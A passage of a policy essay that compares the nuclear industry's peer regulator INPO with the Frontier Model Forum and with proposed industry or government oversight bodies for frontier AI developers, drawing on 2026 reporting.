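American reactors have become much safer by the usual measures. *Changing Business as Usual* reports that automatic emergency shutdowns, which are triggered when safety systems detect a fault, had fallen significantly by 2011. The industry had also cut its collective radiation accident rate to about a sixth of the 1980s level, and plants ran more efficiently.

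INPO probably contributed, since it worked directly on operator training and on habits that cause unplanned shutdowns. But in the same years, the NRC imposed stricter requirements after Three Mile Island, and operators gained decades of experience with designs that had been fairly new in 1979. Shutdowns also cost money, so utilities had reason to prevent them anyway. In *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), an American Nuclear Society interview, Place, who works at INPO, gives the utilities' own teams most of the credit and describes INPO as one of several industry bodies that helped.

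Researchers cannot easily separate these causes, because every utility joined INPO and left no American nuclear plants outside it for comparison. Economists studying lenders had a comparison group, because some lenders lost their examiners in the 1980s and others kept them. The measures can also miss problems, since a plant can go years without an emergency shutdown while acid eats through its reactor lid.

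The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has sometimes criticised both INPO and the NRC for not inspecting plants rigorously enough. It also questions whether an industry-funded body can judge the industry impartially.

A comparison group for INPO's members may now be emerging. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that every nuclear utility still belongs to INPO, but several reactor start-ups are balking at joining. Peer pressure works less well on companies that do not yet see the existing utilities as their peers. TerraPower was the first advanced reactor developer to join, according to ANS's *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*.

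### The Frontier Model Forum

AI's nearest equivalent is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. According to an article in Lawfare, every major American developer except xAI belongs to it, but it lacks legal authority, mandatory membership and government oversight.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists the Forum's areas of work as biological risk, cybersecurity, safety frameworks, the science of testing and information-sharing. Information-sharing comes closest to what INPO does. The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing* explains that members signed an agreement in March 2025 to tell one another about weaknesses in models, such as ways around their safeguards; threats, such as groups trying to misuse models; and dangerous capabilities.

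| | INPO | Frontier Model Forum, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | All nuclear utilities, with strong pressure from their insurer | Voluntary; most leading American developers, but not xAI |
| Evaluations | Peer teams inspect and grade every site | No inspections or grades |
| Sanctions | Explanation to other chief executives, higher premiums, possible loss of insurance | None comparable |
| Link to a regulator | Regular meetings; the NRC can read evaluations and close a plant | Publishes advice and testifies to Congress; no regulator supervises it |

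Forum members sometimes share information for commercial reasons. City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment* reports that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have used the Forum to exchange information about rivals that train cheaper models on answers from the three companies' models. All three lose money from this copying, so sharing is easy. INPO's system depends on members telling competitors about embarrassing failures in their own tests, which is much harder.

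The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) argues that information sharing and incident reporting are separate tools, and that a mechanism that confuses them may suit neither purpose. This is sensible, because a developer should be able to warn its peers about a suspected weakness before it knows whether anything reportable has happened. But it also means the Forum's exchanges are no substitute for reports to a regulator.

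Rees's argument applies only partly to AI. One developer's trouble can spread to another, as in June 2026, when OpenAI was asked to limit its own release within two weeks of the American government's action against Anthropic's models. But unlike utilities in 1979, AI developers compete for the same customers, and a company whose rival has to withdraw a product may gain more from the new business than it loses in public trust.

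### Proposals for an AI equivalent

The most detailed plans for AI in 2026 are modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) writes that he proposed such a body for AI in April, Google adopted the idea in June, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, endorsed it in July. Days later, Bloomberg reported that the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had helped develop a plan for such a body under the SEC.

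Thomas would make membership compulsory for any developer with a model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, ten times the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. Independent members would outnumber industry members on the board by two or three. The body's own staff would audit developers and test their models, including those for internal use. A government agency would have to approve every rule, could write one itself if the body failed to, and could punish developers directly. A levy on companies that sell computing power would fund the body, so that no developer could threaten to withhold its contribution.

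These provisions are meant to answer the objection that industry would capture the body. Thomas also expects developers to want their rivals scrutinised, although five companies that all dislike a test could instead agree to drop it. He concedes that Congress could in theory give an ordinary regulator the same advantages, including high salaries and quick rule-making, but thinks it never would.

The developers' own plan involves less government. On 15 September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). They had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. They now hope to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027 without that oversight, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic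 plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The authority would set standards for pre-release testing and incident reporting, and certify outside auditors. Reports of the plan do not explain how the authority would enforce any of this.

The new body may also leave out important companies. Its founders do not expect it to cover Meta or many developers of open models at first, according to 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. Some people in the industry fear that three large companies would write standards that smaller rivals had no part in and could not easily meet. Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organisation would solve the problem, and said companies and policymakers sometimes create new ones in response to public worry.

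Others object to developers judging themselves at all. In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation calls for binding federal standards that draw on the best industry practice. It argues that there is no transparency if only the leading developers can tell whether a standard still matches what the newest models can do. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, proposes that developers pay for shared testing tools but leave the evaluations to institutions that serve the public interest. This would lose some of INPO's main strength, its use of evaluators who have done the job themselves. But a utility gains little commercially from what its staff learn at another utility's plant, whereas a Google engineer evaluating OpenAI could learn a great deal that is useful to Google.

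The American government has so far chosen something between these positions. In late September, six companies, including Meta and xAI, signed a White House commitment to independent audits and strong internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The White House has since given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. If developers hire lenient auditors, it has no power comparable to the NRC's power to close a plant. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), three bills before Congress would provide such a power by creating a regulator in the Commerce Department and letting the government block dangerous models.
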